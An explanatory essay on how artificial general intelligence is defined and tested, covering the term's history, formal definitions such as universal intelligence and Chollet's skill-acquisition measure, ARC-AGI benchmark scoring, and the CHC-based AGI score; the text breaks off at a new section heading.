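# Criteria for calling an AI system artificial general intelligence, and the role of emergent capabilities

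## What the term means and what a claim of AGI involves

Artificial general intelligence (AGI) means an AI system whose abilities are about as broad as a human's and meet some stated standard. A chess program does not qualify, however well it plays, because it can only play chess. A system that could draft a contract, fix a software bug, plan a trip and learn an unfamiliar game might qualify, depending on how well the standard required it to do each task. METR, an organisation that tests advanced AI systems, gives the common definition in its overview *AGI*: a hypothetical system that matches or exceeds human abilities across the vast majority of cognitive tasks.

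Researchers have not agreed on how broad a system's abilities must be to count as AGI, or which humans to compare it with. The AGI Society, which organises the field's annual research conference, points out in *Evaluating Recent Claims of AGI* (2026) that there is also no generally accepted test. It was responding to the president of OpenAI and the chief executive of Nvidia, who had both said in September 2026 that AGI was here but had given no definition or threshold.

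### From a paper on arms races to a company goal

The term "artificial general intelligence" goes back at least to 1997, when Mark Gubrud of the University of Maryland used it in *Nanotechnology and International Security*, a paper for a conference on molecular nanotechnology. Gubrud feared that automated weapons production would start an arms race too fast for diplomacy to stop, and he needed a name for the software that would run the factories and the armies. Under his definition, the systems had to rival or surpass the human brain in complexity and speed, be able to acquire, manipulate and reason with general knowledge, and be usable in essentially any phase of industrial or military operations that would otherwise need a human intelligence. Gubrud cared whether a machine could replace a person in tasks such as running a mine, flying an aeroplane or planning a battle, and he did not require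 it to be conscious or built like a brain.

The people who popularized the term had not read him. In *Who coined the term “AGI”?*, Goertzel recalls that around 2002 he and Cassio Pennachin were editing a book on AI with broad abilities at the human level and beyond, and could not find a title. "Real AI" seemed too controversial. The futurist Ray Kurzweil was using "strong AI", but that implied that existing programs were weak, which did not fit the chess computer Deep Blue. Philosophers also already used the phrase for a thesis about whether machines have minds. Shane Legg, a researcher who had worked for Goertzel, suggested "artificial general intelligence", which gave the editors the contrast they wanted with "narrow" AI built for a single job.

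Goertzel conceded that the name was imperfect, since no real intelligence is totally general and nobody has a fully clear idea of what "intelligence" means. Legg had co-written a paper that collected more than seventy definitions of it. He later told the journalist Will Douglas Heaven that he had no especially clear definition of AGI in mind and was thinking of it "more as a field of study, rather than an artifact". That probably accounts for some of the later trouble, because a loose name is adequate for a field of study, but when people apply it to a product, someone has to decide whether the product qualifies.

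*How AGI became the most consequential conspiracy theory of our time* (Heaven, 2025), an article in MIT Technology Review, traces how the term spread beyond this small community. Goertzel gave Heaven three explanations. The first was the annual conference, which began in 2008 and drew more students every year. The second was Legg, who took the term to DeepMind, the AI company he co-founded in 2010, which later merged with Google. Legg remembers "an astonishing amount of eye-rolling" at conferences in those days. The third was investors. Peter Thiel heard about AGI from Goertzel, who did some work at Thiel's hedge fund, and from Eliezer Yudkowsky, who was warning that it would kill everyone. According to Heaven, Yudkowsky introduced Thiel to DeepMind's founders, and Thiel became one of the company's first big backers. In 2014, Nick Bostrom's book *Superintelligence* brought Yudkowsky's worries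 to a much wider audience, including Elon Musk. A year later, Musk and Thiel helped set up OpenAI, whose declared purpose was to build AGI safely.

OpenAI's 2018 charter describes AGI as "highly autonomous systems that outperform humans at most economically valuable work", which is close to Gubrud's idea of replacement but leaves out military uses. Other companies have since announced the same goal, and very large sums now depend on it. In October 2025 the cognitive scientist Gary Marcus, a long-standing critic of the industry, spoke of "literally a trillion dollar bet" that AGI is near, R&D World reported. OpenAI and Microsoft reportedly defined AGI in terms of profit.

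Hanna and Bender (2025), in *The Myth of AGI*, conclude that "AGI" is a vague label whose definitions mostly suit the people trying to build or fund it. They point to Mark Zuckerberg, who has said he has no "one-sentence, pithy definition" of what his company is pursuing. This is good evidence that vagueness is convenient, but weaker evidence that nobody could write a definition worth testing, and several groups have tried. Aguilera Briones (2026), in *Definitional alignment before capability alignment*, is more useful on the conflict of interest. The paper argues that an author's profiting from a criterion does not make it false, but does make it suspect as a public standard, much like a safety rule drafted by the firm that has to obey it.

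### Generality and performance

Much of the argument about AGI comes from confusing generality, the range of tasks a system handles, with performance, how well it does each one. Musser, in *AI labs are claiming “AGI” is imminent*, uses two examples to show that they can vary independently. A pocket calculator is superhuman at arithmetic and useless for anything else. The first large language models, programs that learn from huge amounts of text to predict the next word, were barely articulate, yet a user could ask them for almost anything that can be put into words.

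Language models can already be called AGI if the term requires only breadth. Blaise Agüera y Arcas, a vice president at Google, takes this view: "We got AGI when we started to have language." People who also require competence will disagree. Google DeepMind's *Levels of AGI*, a 2023 framework that grades both breadth and competence, put ChatGPT and Gemini at its lowest AGI level, "Emerging AGI", because they covered many domains but performed below the median skilled person in most of them. The two sides may agree about what the systems could do and differ only in how they define AGI.

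Agüera y Arcas emphasizes language because the seemingly narrow task of predicting the next word well requires grammar and a great deal of knowledge about the world. In his view, a system that masters this task gains an open-ended range of other abilities. In 2023 he and Peter Norvig of Stanford argued that AGI had arrived, on the grounds that language models could do things nobody had directly trained them to do. Emergence matters to this debate because many people treat an ability as a sign of generality if it was not directly trained or if it appears suddenly as models grow.

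Joscha Bach, another early AGI researcher, is unpersuaded. He told Musser that a truly intelligent system should not have to consume the whole internet first, and that it should be more compact than a person, have read less, and learn better. He is objecting to the resources a system needs to acquire its abilities, which a chart of generality against performance does not show.

The level of performance people mean by "AGI" has also shifted. Early researchers expected machines to pass the human level and keep improving, and Goertzel calls that level "an arbitrary point". Many people now use "AGI" to mean something far above human level, which used to have a separate name, superintelligence, and a few use it to mean consciousness. People who use either meaning will reject evidence that would satisfy Gubrud.

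### The vocabulary of testing

A model is the program that training produces, such as GPT-6 Astra. An agent is a model run in a loop in which it acts, receives the result and acts again. The harness is the software around the model that feeds it information, keeps its memory and carries out its actions. A benchmark is a fixed set of tasks with a scoring rule, and a human baseline is the measured performance of a stated group of people on those tasks. A benchmark is saturated when the best systems score so high that it no longer separates them.

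One result illustrates most of these. ARC-AGI-3 is a benchmark that puts an agent into unfamiliar interactive environments without instructions, so it has to discover the goal itself. The AGI Society reports that Astra scored 62.7% with the standard harness and 99.9% with one that preserved the model's reasoning between requests. It needed fewer actions than the median human baseline on 96% of the levels. The second score saturates the benchmark, but ARC Prize, which runs it, had cautioned against treating saturation as proof of AGI.

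### The parts of a claim

Anyone who calls a system AGI relies on five things, stated or not: a definition, a comparison group, a pass mark, a set of test conditions, and evidence about one named system. Majumdar (2026), in *The Relativity of AGI*, puts much the same requirement in mathematical form. He treats AGI as a statement with blanks to fill in:

$$\mathrm{AGI}(A \mid \mathcal{T}, \mu, \Pi, B)$$

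*A* is the system. $\mathcal{T}$ is the family of tasks that count, and μ is how likely each task is to come up. Π is the measure of performance, and *B* is the budget of computing power, memory, number of attempts, time, and calls to outside tools. Majumdar holds that if the speaker does not specify these, the claim is undefined and no experiment could show whether it is true.

A definition of AGI specifies what sort of achievement counts. This might be output on a set of tasks, the replacement of paid workers, a full profile of mental abilities, or the speed of learning something new, which are all different quantities. *Artificial Adaptive Intelligence* (2026) traces much of the confusion over whether AGI exists to people using different definitions without saying so. A usable definition also fixes its tasks before the results come in, so that the claimant can't pick the ones the system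 does well. It also specifies whether the system must set its own goals or may just answer when asked. Aguilera Briones accepts either choice and objects only to leaving it unspecified, because a judge then can't tell whether prompted answers count.

A claim that a system is "better than a human" also depends on the comparison group, which could be the median adult, a well-educated adult, an expert in the field or everybody alive. Majumdar would drop the human comparison entirely. He argues that people vary too much in education, culture and access to tools to form one standard, and that human ability is itself fitted to a narrow range of familiar tasks. People are very bad at large-scale arithmetic, for example. But testers can deal with the variation by naming the group they are using. The narrowness does show that humans are not general in any strict mathematical sense, but hardly anyone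 who asks whether a machine is AGI means that.

The pass mark is the score a system must reach, together with the rule for combining its results across tasks. The rule can matter as much as the score. Majumdar defines two rules. The first takes the average score over all tasks, weighted by how likely each task is to come up. The second takes the highest score that the system reaches on all but a small permitted share of tasks. Suppose a system gets full marks on 90% of tasks and zero on the rest. Its average is 0.9, but if the permitted share of failures is 5%, its score under the second rule is zero.

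Test conditions cover the budget *B* and the harness, which together set how long the system may run, how many attempts it gets, which tools it may use, and what it may remember. A claim of AGI should state these conditions because they can change the result. Astra's ARC-AGI-3 scores differ by 37 points between two harnesses, so with any pass mark between 63% and 99%, it would have failed with one and passed with the other.

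Last, the evidence has to concern the system named in the claim. Companies release news about several models at once, and one model gets credit for another's results. Within days of the September claims, OpenAI announced a solution to the Navier–Stokes problem, a famous open question about the equations of fluid flow. An unreleased and more capable model had produced the proof, and Astra had formalised and verified it. The AGI Society therefore treats the result as evidence about OpenAI's research in general, not as a demonstrated capability of Astra. The Society acknowledges a similar gap in its own table of proposed tests. For Turing's imitation game, in which a machine tries to pass for a person in conversation, the entry for Astra reads only "Prior GPT evidence".

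How exact the criteria for AGI must be depends on their use. Aguilera Briones notes that researchers who only want a shared vocabulary can tolerate some vagueness, and that people who set a threshold to trigger safety precautions early should accept some false alarms. Forecasters need a target they can track, which is why *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (2026) sorts out the competing definitions before it assesses any predictions. The criteria must be most exact for a public yes-or-no verdict that affects money or regulation, because people with opposing interests have to be able to check it.

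Aguilera Briones examines the claim that current systems are AGI because they outperform a well-educated adult on many cognitive tasks. The claim can be true if "outperform" means producing better output on each task, provided one accepts the chosen tasks as broad enough. It is false if AGI is defined as matching that adult across the whole range of human mental abilities. The systems that researchers tested against that standard in 2025 were strong on knowledge but had critical deficits in long-term memory. Newer systems might do better under both definitions, but anyone claiming they are AGI would still have to say which definition applies.

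A defender of the claim can reply that the second definition is too strict, because a system that does most of what an educated adult is paid to do should not also need an adult's memory to qualify. This reply has some force, but it is an argument for choosing one definition over another, and more test results from the same systems would not settle that choice.

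## Defining AGI by the ability to learn new things

Some definitions of AGI are based on how well a system handles unfamiliar tasks rather than on what it can already do. This is because developers who know which exams count can train a system on them, and a pass then reflects that preparation as much as the system's own ability. Under these definitions, a system that knew very little but learned anything quickly would be closer to AGI than one that could pass every professional exam but never learn anything new.

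### Universal intelligence

The most general definition of this kind comes from Shane Legg, who had suggested the name AGI, and the theorist Marcus Hutter. In *Universal Intelligence* (2007), they reviewed expert definitions of human intelligence and condensed them into a single definition, an agent's general ability to achieve goals in a wide range of environments.

To make this exact, they let an agent and an environment take turns. The agent picks an action, and the environment returns an observation and a reward, which is a number between 0 and 1. The agent gets no other instructions, so it has to work out from the rewards what it should be doing, much as a laboratory rat does. Chess, a maze and a game of guessing coin tosses all fit this scheme. The agent's universal intelligence is then:

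$$\Upsilon(\pi) := \sum_{\mu \in E} 2^{-K(\mu)} V_{\mu}^{\pi}$$

- π is the agent, a rule that gives the probability of each possible next action, given everything that has happened so far.
- μ is a single environment, and *E* is the set of all environments whose behaviour a computer program can describe and whose rewards never add up to more than 1.
- $V_{\mu}^{\pi}$ is the total reward that agent π can expect to collect in environment μ over an unlimited future.
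- *K*(μ) is the Kolmogorov complexity of the environment, meaning the length in bits of the shortest program that describes it.
- $2^{-K(\mu)}$ is the weight of the environment. Each extra bit of description halves it.
- Υ (upsilon) is the sum, the agent's score.

Some weighting is unavoidable, because nobody can give equal weight to infinitely many environments. Legg and Hutter give simpler environments more weight because of Occam's razor, the principle of preferring the simplest explanation consistent with the data. For example, most people continue the sequence 2, 4, 6, 8 with 10, although a longer polynomial fits the same four numbers and gives 58. Legg and Hutter count this preference for simplicity as part of intelligence, and under their weighting, agents that have it score higher on average.

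The formula ranks simple cases sensibly. Deep Blue gets a very low score because it does well in only one fairly complex environment, chess, and is useless in the others. It scores lower than a crude program that only keeps a table of which action brought the most reward after each observation. AIXI, a theoretical agent that Hutter had defined earlier and that nobody can build, scores highest. Legg and Hutter did not know where a human would score, so anyone using the scale to define AGI would have to find the human level on it.

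Nobody can calculate Υ exactly, because finding the shortest program for an environment would require trying all the shorter ones, and no general method can tell which of those run forever. Legg and Hutter accept this and compare intelligence with randomness, which mathematicians also define in a way that no finite set of tests can confirm. If a fixed set of tests defined randomness, someone could build a sequence with an obvious pattern that passed them all. The same problem applies to any benchmark treated as the definition of AGI.

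The weights are a more serious problem. A program's length depends on the language it is written in, or formally on the choice of "reference machine". Legg and Hutter reply that changing the machine changes *K* by at most a constant, the length of a translating program. But *K* is in an exponent, so a constant of ten bits can change an environment's weight about a thousandfold. Michael Timothy Bennett (2025), in *What the F*ck Is Artificial General Intelligence?*, cites a result that the right choice of machine can make any software agent score as optimal. *A Decision Theoretic Perspective on Artificial Superintelligence* (2025) accepts the link between intelligence and good decisions in many environments but rejects the appeal to Occam's razor used to justify the weights.

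In *Measuring universal intelligence*, Hernández-Orallo and Dowe (2010) tried to turn the definition into a practical test. They found that drawing a random sample of environments by weight does not work, because the simplest one would come up half the time, and the sixteen or so with a complexity of four bits or less would carry about 95% of the weight. Many simple environments are also useless for testing because they give the same reward whatever the agent does.

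They therefore kept only environments in which the agent can always affect its reward, and balanced them so that random behaviour earns zero on average. They replaced *K* with a computable measure that takes running time into account. The test starts with the simplest environment and a very short time slice, such as a microsecond. Each new environment gets a longer slice. Its complexity goes up if the agent has just done well and down if the agent has done badly, in proportion to the reward, and no environment appears twice. They call the test "anytime" because the examiner can stop it at any moment and read off an estimate, which gets better the longer the test runs.

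Without the proportional steps, an agent could score nearly full marks on an easy environment, narrowly fail the next one to get sent back down, and repeat this forever. Starting at the lowest level also means that the examiner doesn't need to know beforehand how clever or fast the agent is. Legg and Veness (2011) made another attempt in *An Approximation of the Universal Intelligence Measure*. They described the original measure as "only asymptotically computable", meaning that a calculation can approach the true value, but nobody can tell how close it is.

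### Skill relative to knowledge and experience

Universal intelligence counts a reward the same whether the agent learned how to earn it or had the answer built in. François Chollet, the AI researcher who created the ARC benchmarks, objected to this kind of measurement. He writes that skill "is merely the output of the process of intelligence". His *On the Measure of Intelligence* (2019) defines intelligence as the efficiency with which a system acquires skill over a range of tasks, given its prior knowledge, its experience and how hard it is to generalise to those tasks. If two systems start with similar knowledge and get the same amount of practice on tasks nobody told them about in advance, the one that ends up with more skill is more intelligent by this definition.

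Chollet's formal definition distinguishes the learner from what it produces. A training algorithm that learns to play games is an "intelligent system", and the frozen network it produces for one game is a "skill program". Today's language models don't fit neatly into either category, because the finished network is a product of training but can also learn to solve an unfamiliar puzzle from a few examples in its input.

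He measures the difficulty of a task *T*, after a course of training *C*, as a ratio:

$$GD_{T,C}^{\theta} = \frac{H(Sol_{T}^{\theta}\mid TrainSol_{T,C}^{opt})}{H(Sol_{T}^{\theta})}$$

*H* is another symbol for program length. The denominator is the length of the shortest program that reaches the required skill θ in the test. The numerator is the length of the shortest program that can build such a solution when it starts from the shortest program that was perfect in training. The ratio is zero if the training solution already works in the test, which means the task required no generalisation, and close to one if the training solution is almost no help. A system earns more credit for skill at tasks with a ratio close to one, and less for skill that its built-in knowledge or long practice can explain.

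Whoever uses the definition has to decide which tasks are worth being good at. If the aim is to measure human-like intelligence, Chollet would give no value to tasks irrelevant to human life. The definition also depends on program length, and Bennett makes the same complaint about it as about Legg and Hutter's. Chollet does not present it as the "one true" definition. *On a measure of intelligence* (2024), a dialogue about his proposal, grants that efficient learning is a manifestation of intelligence but doubts that the everyday notion reduces to it. That seems right, since people call an experienced surgeon intelligent without asking how many operations she needed to become skilled. The narrower notion is still useful for AGI because it distinguishes a system that can learn a new field from one that can only work in fields it has already learned.

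### Adaptation and the artificial scientist

Pei Wang, a computer scientist at Temple University, objects to measuring intelligence by the problems a system solves. In *On Defining Artificial Intelligence* (2019), he defines it as adaptation with insufficient knowledge and resources. This insufficiency has three parts. The system has limited processing power and memory. It works in real time, so new tasks can arrive at any moment and a late answer may be worthless. It is also open, meaning nobody restricts the content of the information or tasks it may receive. Under these conditions no solution is guaranteed to be correct, and the best a system can do is rely on past experience and revise its beliefs as it gains more.

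Wang counts only adaptation within the lifetime of a single system, which excludes evolution. He considers a system adaptive if it adjusts sensibly to its experience, even if the world then changes and the adjustment backfires. For him, the opposite of intelligence is a fixed ability, such as an animal's instinct or an ordinary computer program, however powerful.

This makes his definition hard to test. His *A General Theory of Intelligence* proposes checking whether a system would reach its goal if the future were consistent with its past experience, which is harder to observe than whether it actually reached the goal. A published reply, *Defining Artificial Intelligence*, suggests giving task success a slightly larger role, since people already judge animals and human experts partly by their success. Anyone judging a public claim of AGI will probably need that change, because without it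 a system could fail every task and still qualify.

Bennett builds on Wang and sets a higher bar, defining an AGI as a system that adapts at least as generally as a human scientist. Such an "artificial scientist" has to choose what to investigate, plan and carry out useful experiments, learn what causes what, and balance gathering knowledge against using it. One system is more adaptable than another if it can complete every task the other can and more. Bennett also counts how much experience a system needs and how much energy it uses. He judges software, hardware and surroundings together, because the same program can succeed on one machine and fail on another.

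This comparison is often inconclusive. If a machine designs better experiments than a human chemist but, unlike the chemist, cannot run a laboratory for a year, Bennett's ordering does not rank them, because neither can do everything the other can. Most comparisons between people and current AI systems are probably like this.

### Why ARC keeps changing its test

ARC Prize, the foundation Chollet started with Mike Knoop, adds a comparison with humans to his idea and defines AGI as a system that can acquire any skill a human can, as efficiently as a human can. Its benchmarks are the most sustained attempt to test a definition of AGI based on learning. Each puzzle in the first version, ARC-AGI-1 (2019), shows a few pairs of coloured grids. The test-taker has to find the rule that turns the first grid of each pair into the second, then apply it to a new grid. The puzzles require only what psychologists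 call core knowledge, such as the idea that objects persist or that one shape can be inside another. Every puzzle uses a different rule, so memorising answers doesn't help.

AI systems made little progress on the puzzles for about five years. According to the foundation's technical report, *ARC-AGI-3* (2026), the winner of the first competition, in 2020, solved about 20% by brute-force search through combinations of hand-written operations, and making language models bigger hardly helped. The first models to make real progress were OpenAI's o1 and o3, which reason at length before answering. ARC-AGI-2 followed in March 2025 with the same format but several interacting rules per puzzle. People took about 300 seconds on average to solve one, compared with 30 seconds for the original puzzles.

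The best verified result on ARC-AGI-2 was only 54% by the end of 2025, but ARC Prize (2025) had already stopped trusting the format. When its staff checked Google's Gemini 3 Deep Think, they noticed that the model's reasoning correctly used ARC's own number codes for colours, although the prompt mentioned neither ARC nor colours. The model had evidently seen a lot of ARC material in training. Keeping the test puzzles secret does not solve this if they closely resemble the public ones. A developer can have a model invent millions of similar puzzles, check its own solutions and train on them, until hardly anything in the secret set is new to it.

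The foundation therefore changed the format for the third version and made the secret tasks deliberately unlike the public ones. It expects to keep making such changes. Chollet will consider AGI to have arrived when nobody can devise tasks that are easy for ordinary people and hard for AI. This is hard to reconcile with the requirement that a definition should fix its tasks before the results come in, because a system that passes one test can then be given another. But publishing the tasks in advance would turn a test of learning into a test of preparation. A workable compromise is to fix the rules for making and scoring tasks and keep the tasks secret.

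### The games, the players and the score

ARC-AGI-3 has 135 small games, of which 25 are public. The player sees a grid of 64 by 64 cells in up to 16 colours and can use at most five keys, an undo button and a click on a cell. An AI system learns from the prompt that it is playing a game and should win, but not what the controls do, what the objects are or what counts as winning. The player has to explore, form a theory of how the game works, guess the goal and plan how to reach it.

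The games contain no words, numbers or familiar symbols, and nothing moves until the player acts. The first level is an easy introduction, and later levels combine what the earlier ones taught. To check that the games differed from one another, the designers used a test based on the same theory of program length that Chollet used. They treated two games as too similar if one program could solve both and was less than half as long as the two separate solutions combined.

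The foundation tested members of the public at a centre in San Francisco to see how well people play the games. ARC Prize's *Measuring Human Performance on ARC-AGI-3* reports 458 participants, while the technical report gives 486 across all the candidate games. Each session lasted 90 minutes and paid about $130, plus $5 for every game solved. Players had never seen the games and had one attempt at each. The designers kept a game only if at least two of the roughly ten people who tried it finished every level.

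The score compares the number of actions an AI system takes with a human baseline, which is roughly the median among the players who completed that level. ARC Prize's *ARC-AGI-3 Scoring Methodology* gives the rule for each level:

$$\text{level score} = \left(\frac{\text{human baseline actions}}{\text{AI actions}}\right)^2$$

The score for a game is the average over its levels, with level 1 counting once, level 2 twice, and so on. Suppose a game has five levels, each with a baseline of 10 actions. A system takes 10 actions on each of the first two levels and 20 on each of the next two, and never finishes the fifth. Its level scores are 1, 1, 0.25, 0.25 and 0, so its game score is:

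$$\frac{1(1)+2(1)+3(0.25)+4(0.25)+5(0)}{1+2+3+4+5}=\frac{4.75}{15}\approx 32\%$$

The system finished four of the five levels but earned less than a third of the marks. Even with perfect efficiency on those four, it could not have scored above 10/15, or 67%. Beating the baseline earns a bonus of up to 15% on each level, which can make up for a weaker level elsewhere in the game, but the total cannot exceed 100%.

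Later levels deserve their heavy weight because models can win a level without understanding it. ARC Prize's *Analyzing GPT-5.5 & Opus 4.7 with ARC-AGI-3* examined 160 recorded games in the spring of 2026 and found that this sometimes happened. In one game, Opus 4.7 finished the first level in 37 actions on the mistaken assumption that a click teleported its character. The second level required the real rule, and the model never recovered from its mistake.

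The Decoder's *ARC-AGI-3 offers $2M to any AI that matches untrained humans* reported that the baseline at launch was the second-best of ten players. ARC Prize relaxed it to the median after finding a level on which an unlucky early choice could ruin a good player's score. The change raised scores by only about half a percentage point.

In *momom2's shortform*, momom2, a reader of the technical report, called the foundation's contrast between games that humans solve 100% of the time and AI systems that scored below 1% "basically p-hacking", which means adjusting an analysis until it gives the desired result. The complaint has some basis. "100%" means that at least two people solved each game, and the published counts for the 25 public games add up to 145 complete solutions in 342 attempts, or 42%. A person picked at random would score well below 100%. The test compares AI systems with people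 who finish the level, at a typical pace for that group. But this makes the test harder for machines, so a low score is weaker evidence that a system is far below ordinary people, and a high score is stronger evidence that it matches them.

### What success at the games is evidence of

In Chollet's terms, the number of actions represents experience, and the unfamiliar games limit the value of prior knowledge. *Transforming Integer Grids to Spatial Intuition* (2026) points out that a system can compute for any length of time between moves without lowering its score, while every exploratory move lowers it steeply. People can also think before they move, but they cannot simulate thousands of possible games in their heads. The score therefore measures how much a system learns from each move, but not how much computation it uses to learn.

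The same paper argues that perception, not planning, determines results on the benchmark. The foundation disagrees because a model that scored zero on one game scored 97% after researchers gave it a hand-made strategy, with the grid presented in the same way. This shows that the model could read the grid well enough for that game, but poor perception of the grid could still have made the rules of other games harder to discover.

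The larger doubt is whether skill at small games carries over to the real world. ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* acknowledges that the games are tightly bounded, with deterministic rules and closed-ended goals. Deterministic rules mean that the same action in the same situation always has the same effect, so one clean experiment can settle a question. A doctor who tries a treatment on one patient learns much less, and a manager may wait a year to find out whether a decision was good. Every game also has a winning state, even if the player has to find it, whereas researchers often don't know whether their question has an answer.

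By Wang's conditions, the games are neither open nor in real time. They require some of what Bennett's scientist does, such as designing a small experiment and revising a theory, but the designers have already chosen the problem and made sure it has a solution. The score also does not depend on whether a system is better at its fiftieth game than at its first, so it cannot measure the slow accumulation of expertise that people rely on in their work.

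A system that cannot learn these games, when untrained people can, does not meet ARC Prize's definition of AGI. In March 2026, that ruled out every leading model. A system that masters them shows that it can learn compact, consistent rule systems from very little experience, which many researchers thought language models could not do. But that alone does not meet the definition, because the games test only a sample of "any skill a human can" acquire.

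### Whether training should count

A person with a few decades of life experience learns one of these games in a few minutes, while a language model comes to it after training on more text than anyone could read in many lifetimes. Joscha Bach takes this prior learning into account when he objects that a truly intelligent system should not need the whole internet first. Chollet's definition does too, since it discounts skill by prior knowledge and experience, and Bennett's explicitly includes both data and energy. Legg and Hutter leave efficiency out of their definition.

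The difficulty is deciding whether to compare training with a person's education or with evolution. If training is like education, language models learn extremely slowly. If it is like evolution, which gave people their brains before they had learned anything, Wang's definition would leave it out, and the comparison would start when the system is given its first new task. Training seems to do some of both, since it produces general abilities along with a vast stock of particular facts, and nobody has a good way to decide how much of it to count as education and how much as evolution.

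When judging a claim of AGI, the content of the training data matters more than the amount. General training data did not obviously help with ARC-AGI-3 at first. GPT-5.5 and Opus 4.7 kept mistaking new games for Tetris, Frogger or Breakout, and wasted moves applying the wrong rules. By contrast, a system trained on thousands of imitation ARC games would have done its learning before the test began. Anyone who claims AGI under a learning-based definition should have to disclose such training, and the result should count for less if there was a lot of it.

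Energy is easier to measure, at least during the test. ARC Prize estimates that a player's brain uses about 0.03 kilowatt-hours in a 90-minute session, or 0.6 cents' worth of electricity. Astra's best run cost nearly $19,000 for 55 games, or about $340 a game, while people were paid roughly $13 for each game they attempted. The price of a model's run includes much besides electricity, so these figures don't directly compare energy use, but the gap is large by any measure. Whether it affects if a system counts as AGI depends on the definition. Under Bennett's, a more efficient chip can make the same software more intelligent, because the chip is part of the system. Under ARC Prize's action score, the chip makes no difference, because the system still needs the same number of moves to learn the game.

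## Defining AGI by a list of human mental abilities

A system could learn new games as fast as a person and still be unable to follow a conversation or remember what happened yesterday. Some researchers therefore define AGI by a list of human mental abilities, test a system on each one, and compare its results with people's. *A Definition of AGI* (Hendrycks, Song and colleagues, 2025) has the most detailed of these lists, and it gives little weight to the skills closest to the ARC puzzles. Working out a rule from examples is worth 4 points out of 100, and adjusting to a rule that changes without warning is worth 1.

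Hendrycks and colleagues define AGI as an AI that matches or exceeds "the cognitive versatility and proficiency of a well-educated adult". The definition requires both generality (breadth of ability) and performance (depth of ability). The paper has more than thirty authors, including the critic Gary Marcus and Kevin McGrew, a psychologist who helped develop the theory of human intelligence that the list is based on.

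### From tests on people to a list

That theory is the Cattell-Horn-Carroll theory, or CHC, which takes its name from three psychologists. Most of the major intelligence tests that clinicians give to individuals now follow it, at least implicitly. It grew out of more than a century of factor analysis, a statistical method for finding which test scores rise and fall together. People with large vocabularies, for example, tend to do well on general knowledge questions, and people who can rotate shapes in their heads tend to be good at folding them too. The link between vocabulary and shape rotation is weaker. Factor analysis accounts for such patterns with a small number of hidden quantities, called factors:

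$$x_{ij} = \lambda_{j1}f_{i1} + \lambda_{j2}f_{i2} + \dots + \lambda_{jk}f_{ik} + e_{ij}$$

Here $x_{ij}$ is person *i*'s score on test *j*, and $f_{i1}$ to $f_{ik}$ are that person's levels on the *k* factors. The loading $\lambda_{j1}$ measures how strongly test *j* depends on the first factor, and $e_{ij}$ covers chance and anything peculiar to that test. The analyst looks for a small set of factors that reproduces the correlations in the data, then names each factor after the tests that load heavily on it. CHC theory arranges the factors in layers, with general intelligence at the top, broad abilities such as visual processing below it, and narrow abilities such as scanning a maze below those.

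### Ten domains and a hundred points

Hendrycks and colleagues took ten domains from the broad abilities and gave each one 10% of an "AGI score", where 100% means AGI. They scored OpenAI's GPT-4 (2023) and GPT-5 (2025).

| Domain | A sample task | GPT-4 | GPT-5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| General knowledge | Say whether a sandwich takes longer to make than a loaf of bread | 8% | 9% |
| Reading and writing | Find the typing errors in a document of several pages | 6% | 10% |
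| Mathematics | Find the side of a triangle from the perimeter of a square | 4% | 10% |
| On-the-spot reasoning | Judge whether a shopper knows that the crisps in a sealed can are mouldy | 0% | 7% |
| Working memory | Add a number to a short list, then reverse the list | 2% | 4% |
| Long-term memory storage | Repeat a phone number after 48 hours of other experiences | 0% | 0% |
| Long-term memory retrieval | List uses for a pencil in one minute | 4% | 4% |
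| Visual processing | Spot that an aeroplane in a picture has lost a wing | 0% | 4% |
| Auditory processing | Say whether two made-up words rhyme | 0% | 6% |
| Speed | Draw as many circles as possible with a mouse in 20 seconds | 3% | 3% |
| **Total** | | **27%** | **57%** |

The first version of the paper gave GPT-5 58%.

Each domain divides into narrower abilities worth a few points each, and a system earns most points by reaching a threshold score on a test. To earn the 2 points for common sense, it must exceed 85% on a test of everyday physical reasoning and 80% on one of everyday moral judgement. To test inductive reasoning, the examiners use two private sets of Raven's Progressive Matrices, a classic intelligence test in which the test-taker completes a pattern of shapes. Each set has a visual and a verbal version. On each version, a system gets no points for a score below the human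 median, 1 point for a score between the median and the 90th percentile, and 2 points for a score above that.

Thresholds like these can hide progress. A system earns 4 points for avoiding hallucinations (confident false statements) only if it hallucinates on less than 5% of the questions in SimpleQA, a factual quiz. *AGI's Last Bottlenecks* (Khoja and Hiscott, 2025) puts GPT-5's rate at more than 30%. If a later model cut the rate to 6%, its users would notice a large improvement, but its AGI score would not change.

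Hendrycks and colleagues describe their framework as a collection of tasks, not a dataset, and usually treat a good benchmark result as necessary but not sufficient. Examiners may use better tests as they appear, and should reword questions to check that a system has not memorised the answers. This flexibility makes the definition harder to game than a fixed benchmark, but two competent examiners could give the same system different scores.

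It is also unclear what a real well-educated adult would score. Full marks in algebra require solving competition-level problems, and a point in science requires the top grade in an American advanced school exam, which roughly one test-taker in five achieves. The visual domain includes making a short video of a bear catching a fish, which hardly anyone can do without tools. Hendrycks and colleagues acknowledge that 100% represents someone highly proficient in everything tested, not someone with a college degree. A score below 100% therefore doesn't show that a system is less able than a typical graduate, and a system at 90% might already outscore most graduates.

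### Where GPT-5 lost its points

GPT-5 lost the most points on long-term memory storage. The examiners present some information, such as a story, a name paired with a face, or a made-up procedure for cleaning data. After the equivalent of 48 hours or a week of other experiences, they ask about it in a new session, with external tools such as internet search turned off. GPT-5 scored zero on all three parts of this domain because its training had finished and a new session kept nothing from the last one. Hendrycks and colleagues compare this to amnesia and warn that developers can mask such a gap by feeding a model very long inputs or connecting it to a search tool.

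Many of the other points GPT-5 lost were for seeing and hearing. It earned full marks for working memory with text, none with sound and 1 point out of 4 with images. Khoja and Hiscott report that it scored 59.7% on MindCube, a test of remembering where things are in a space, while the framework requires more than 90%. On part of SPACE, a spatial reasoning test, it scored 70.8%. People scored 88.9%, and GPT-4o, an earlier OpenAI model, had scored 43.8% the year before. The best models of the time did little better than chance at judging whether the events in a video were physically possible.

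Khoja, who co-wrote the definition, and Hiscott expected ordinary engineering to close all of these gaps except memory storage. They thought memory storage needed a breakthrough, though probably no bigger than the one that produced the first reasoning models in 2024. Khoja estimated a 50% chance that a public model would score above 95% by the end of 2028, and an 80% chance by the end of 2030.

In August 2026, the website for *A Definition of AGI*, by Hendrycks, Song and colleagues, still listed scores only for GPT-4 and GPT-5. GPT-5, which scored 57%, was released in August 2025, so its score can't be used to judge systems from late 2026. Some of the points it missed have probably been easy for later systems to gain. Astra's results on ARC-AGI-3, for example, suggest that it would earn the point for adapting to changing rules, which GPT-5 did not. A current system's results in mathematics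 or games don't show whether it stores memories well enough to pass the 48-hour tests.

### Google DeepMind's list

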